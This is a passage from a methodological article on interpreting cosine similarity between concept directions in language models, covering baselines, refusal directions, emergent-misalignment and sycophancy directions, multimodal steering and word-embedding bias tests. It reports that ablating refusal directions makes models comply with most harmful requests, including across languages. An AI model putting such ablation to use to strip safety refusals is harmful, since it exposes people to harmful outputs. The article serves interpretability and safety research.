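| Within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Same pairs, with signs flipped at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The second row also shows how much of the concept direction lies in the eight dimensions. For random directions within those dimensions, the average squared cosine with the concept direction is one-eighth of the share of its squared length that lies there. The share is therefore 8 × 0.338², or about 91 percent. *Concepts Whisper* found that concept directions tend to avoid high-variance directions, so the share needs checking for each concept.

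Flipping the signs of the pairs gives an even higher chance level, for a different reason. Each pair's difference contains some of the concept, so a random mixture of signs still tends to point forward or backward along the concept direction. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the unit vector along the average difference, Luo and colleagues show that

standard deviation of cosine ≈ (root-mean-square of dᵢ · u) / (root-mean-square length of dᵢ)

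The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, so collecting more pairs won't lower this chance level. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, that level ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Sign flips are useful for testing whether one direction's effect depends on its labels, but they are a poor model of two unrelated concepts.

Random groups of unrelated prompts make a better baseline because they keep the model's covariance without containing the concept. For similar reasons, *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) uses random data with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors as its main baseline. It treats a result as weak evidence if it beats only isotropic random data. According to the paper, shrinkage can also make the main baseline more isotropic than the real data, which would set the chance level too low.

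### Refusal directions

Joad and colleagues took cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as a sign that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. These cosines are hard to interpret because they computed most of the eleven directions by subtracting an average over harmless prompts drawn from one shared pool. If three group averages vary independently and by the same amount, two differences that share one of the averages have an expected cosine of 0.5, since the shared average contributes half of each squared length. Unrelated kinds of request could therefore produce cosines in the reported range.

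Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, and that the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal. At the strength reported for Gemma, however, the model refused at least 92 percent of harmful requests and 93 percent of harmless ones with every direction, which leaves little room for differences. With weaker steering, they found a similar trade-off, with some directions taking effect more gradually.

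Luo and colleagues' data may help explain why directions with a cosine of 0.5 can act alike. They scaled the directions so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, then measured the effect on sycophancy. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original direction had 73 percent of its effect, and those with about 0.5 had 85 percent. Directions with a cosine near −0.9 had a strong opposite effect. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

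Even directions drawn at random from the whole space had 26.5 percent of the effect on average. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so effects proportional to the cosine would average to zero. The 26.5 percent must come from the model's general response to being disturbed. Without random controls, researchers running a steering experiment could mistake that response for evidence of a shared mechanism.

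Other work also finds different directions with similar effects. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) found that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions control them about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared steering vectors made with seven ways of writing the training prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly.

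Braun also used 36 datasets to study why steering works for some behaviours and not others. Steering was more reliable when the individual pairs' differences pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Low agreement between pairs is therefore a useful warning that steering may be unreliable, but a shared topic or answer format can also make pairs agree.

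Ablation separates the refusal directions more clearly than steering does. In Qwen-7B, ablating one direction made the model stop refusing 73.5 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while ablating another did so for 0.9 percent. In Gemma, ablating a single-category direction did so for at most 14.1 percent, but ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories did so for 81.1 percent.

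### Refusal across languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that refusal directions in different languages were strongly aligned. Their cosine similarities peaked around layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B. Ivanova extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. The Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged from it.

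Bashkir and Tajik might seem to have their own refusal mechanisms, but the interventions point to a simpler explanation. The model already complied with 87.9 percent of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik, so Ivanova measured the effect of ablation as

(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the English direction closed more than half of the remaining gap in both languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction had a negative effect on Bashkir (−1.30), and ablating the Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik. These two directions probably capture little of the refusal mechanism, because the model rarely refuses in either language.

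A low cosine between two concept directions can mean that one of them is badly estimated. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same true direction, and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is only about 0.49. Computing each direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and comparing the two results reveals this problem.

### Misalignment directions

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found cosines mostly above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets, and argued that the models converge on one representation.

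Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the average was −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. When they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the new direction in Qwen2.5-32B had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original.

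The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. This is strong evidence against treating the two directions as interchangeable. However, no random direction was ablated for comparison, so the increase might not be specific to insecure code.

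Nadaf's 0.90 is consistent with these results, because all three models compared had learned from advice, the format for which Li and colleagues also found high cosines. Nadaf's baseline is more informative than most because it uses models with random fine-tuning weights of matched size. These scored 0.16, or 0.11 after Nadaf removed the component they all shared, whereas random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions would score 0.014. The realistic chance level of 0.11 is about eight times the value for random directions, but 0.90 is still far above it.

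In another test, comparison with a random baseline made a result look more specific to persona than it was. Nadaf told the original model that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, had it read identical answers in both cases, and extracted a four-dimensional "persona" subspace from the differences in each of four domains. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would (0.513 against 0.0008), but subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. Better evidence for a distinct persona representation is the overlap of only 0.182 between the core shared by the persona subspaces and the core shared by the style subspaces.

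Training gradients show the same pattern. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely, thousands of times the value for a random direction. But the first step on harmless chat had a higher cosine, 0.0233.

Nadaf also intervened on the activations. Removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5 percent. Adding it to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent, and a random vector of the same length had no such effect. However, a random subspace normally contains much less of the activations' variance than a dominant one, so removing it disturbs the model less. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment lacked a control matched for variance. Removing the persona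 subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to teach.

### Steering vectors shared by text and images

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from text also works on images. They used three models that generate both text and image tokens with the same weights. They computed each direction from 100 pairs of either texts, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or images, such as happy and sad edits of the same AI-generated image. An AI judge compared steered and unsteered outputs. Recovery is the transferred direction's success divided by the success of a direction computed from the same kind of data as the output.

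In the middle layers of UniAR, one of the three models, the average cosine was 0.75 between random text activations, 0.74 between image activations, and 0.65 between text and image activations. After scaling to length 1 and centering, the averages were 0.17, 0.16 and −0.17. The last average is negative because Zeng and colleagues centered the activations by subtracting the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, which leaves the two groups with equal and opposite offsets. Centering doesn't affect the steering vectors, because they are differences of means.

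| Concept (UniAR, middle layers) | Cosine of text and image vectors | Recovery, text to image | Recovery, image to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Left or right | −0.02 | 0.07 | too weak to measure |

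The happy–sad directions in text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.47, even though the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. Comparing positions instead of directions would have shown only the difference between text and images.

Zeng and colleagues set the chance level for cosine similarity at 0.016. This assumes that variance is equal in all directions, so the true level could be much higher. The near-zero cosines for depth, size, and left or right are reassuring, because a dominant direction present in every vector would have pushed them away from zero too. Cosines between mismatched concepts, such as emotion in text and age in images, would be a better baseline and can be computed from the same vectors.

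The cosine predicted transfer only in some cases. In UniAR, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.76 from text to images but 0.17 in the other direction. In Emu3.5 the two correlations were −0.27 and 0.47, and in Liquid they were −0.12 and 0.69. Each correlation uses seven concepts at three depths, so the 21 points are not independent and the reported significance is overstated. The clearest exception in the table is the concept of depth, whose two vectors are almost perpendicular but work almost equally well. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out a shared effect on the output.

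### Word-association bias scores after whitening

Bias audits also compare cosines between groups of vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) asks, for example, whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers rather than family. For each word w, it computes

s(w) = average cosine with attribute set A − average cosine with attribute set B

The effect size is the difference between the two target groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all target words.

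In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten such tests on seven models before and after ZCA whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening, 10 gained it and 48 stayed the same. The table gives examples, where positive values indicate the stereotypical or expected association. The contrastive models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained to spread sentence vectors apart.

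| Association | Model | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| European-American names with pleasant words | GloVe | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Same | GPT-2 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Same, with fewer names | Contrastive RoBERTa | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Men's names with careers | word2vec | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Science with male terms | BERT | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| Maths with male terms | GPT-2 | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words | GPT-2 | −0.87 | 1.05 |
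| Same | Contrastive RoBERTa | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| Mental illness with temporary conditions | GPT-2 | −0.01 | 1.55 |

Measured racial bias mostly shrank after whitening, and the three race tests account for eight of the 12 results that lost significance. Gender results moved in both directions. GPT-2's associations of maths and science with male terms changed sign, but neither was significant before or after. Its association between instruments and pleasant words went from strongly negative to strongly positive. People would expect a positive association, since the comparison group is weapons.

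Uniformly compressing cosines can't make a real association lose significance. Adding a constant to every cosine leaves s unchanged, and multiplying every cosine by a constant scales the numerator and denominator of the effect size equally. Ono and colleagues suggest that severe anisotropy compresses cosines until real associations are no longer significant, but high-variance directions, which affect some words more than others, are a more likely cause. This fits the results, in which RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had one change in significance and word2vec, with an average of 0.059, had three.

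Whether the whitened scores are more accurate depends on the model. In GPT-2, whitening raised the rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.263 to 0.620 on one benchmark, so there is little reason to trust its original bias scores. In word2vec, the correlation fell from 0.686 to 0.661, which gives no reason to prefer the whitened scores. Whitening could have reduced the measured racial bias by removing a frequency effect, if the groups of names differ in frequency, or by weakening a real association that lies along a high-variance direction. Removing the top components and checking what they encode would help distinguish these explanations.

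### A reporting standard

These cases suggest four things to report with any cosine between concept directions:

1. **The anisotropy of the activations**, at the layer and token positions used. The participation ratio matters more here than the random-pair cosine, because a difference of means has already removed the offset.
2. **The cosines of random contrasts from the same model.** These should use unrelated prompts, with the same group sizes and pooling as the real directions. If the real directions share a comparison group, the random ones should too. Cosines between directions from separate halves of the data show how reliable each estimate is.
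3. **The result under two corrections that weight directions differently**, such as top-component removal and whitening, with the covariance estimated on other data. Centering doesn't count as one of them. The causal inner product is another option, but it depends on its own assumptions about which concepts are independent.
4. **An intervention or a behavioural test.** Each direction should change the behaviour in the other language, model or kind of data, and by more than random directions do. Luo and colleagues recommend setting every direction's strength on neutral text, without looking at the behaviour under study. The strength should also be low enough that the outcome can still vary.

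Concept directions from models with different coordinates need to be aligned before their cosine similarity is meaningful. The random contrasts used as a baseline need the same alignment, because a flexible alignment can make unrelated directions match, as it can with learned features.

### Similar directions and different conduct

Two directions can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong label. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy direction on questions where the user was wrong and on matching questions where the user was right. With two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, which is what an ordinary evaluation would measure. It lowered the score in three of the four when the user was right. The direction may have made the models more contrary rather than more truthful. If so, finding exactly the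 same direction in another model would be evidence that both models can be made contrary.

Comparing concept directions also doesn't measure how strongly a model uses them. In Ivanova's tests, the refusal directions for English and Belarusian were closely aligned, and ablating the English one raised compliance in Belarusian from 24 to 99 percent, so the two languages seem to share a mechanism. Yet without any intervention, the model complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English and 24.7 percent in Belarusian. Harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated in Belarusian, so the shared mechanism received a weaker signal. Likewise, we can't predict how either of two models will respond to an emotional prompt from similar emotion geometry of the kind Jeong measured.
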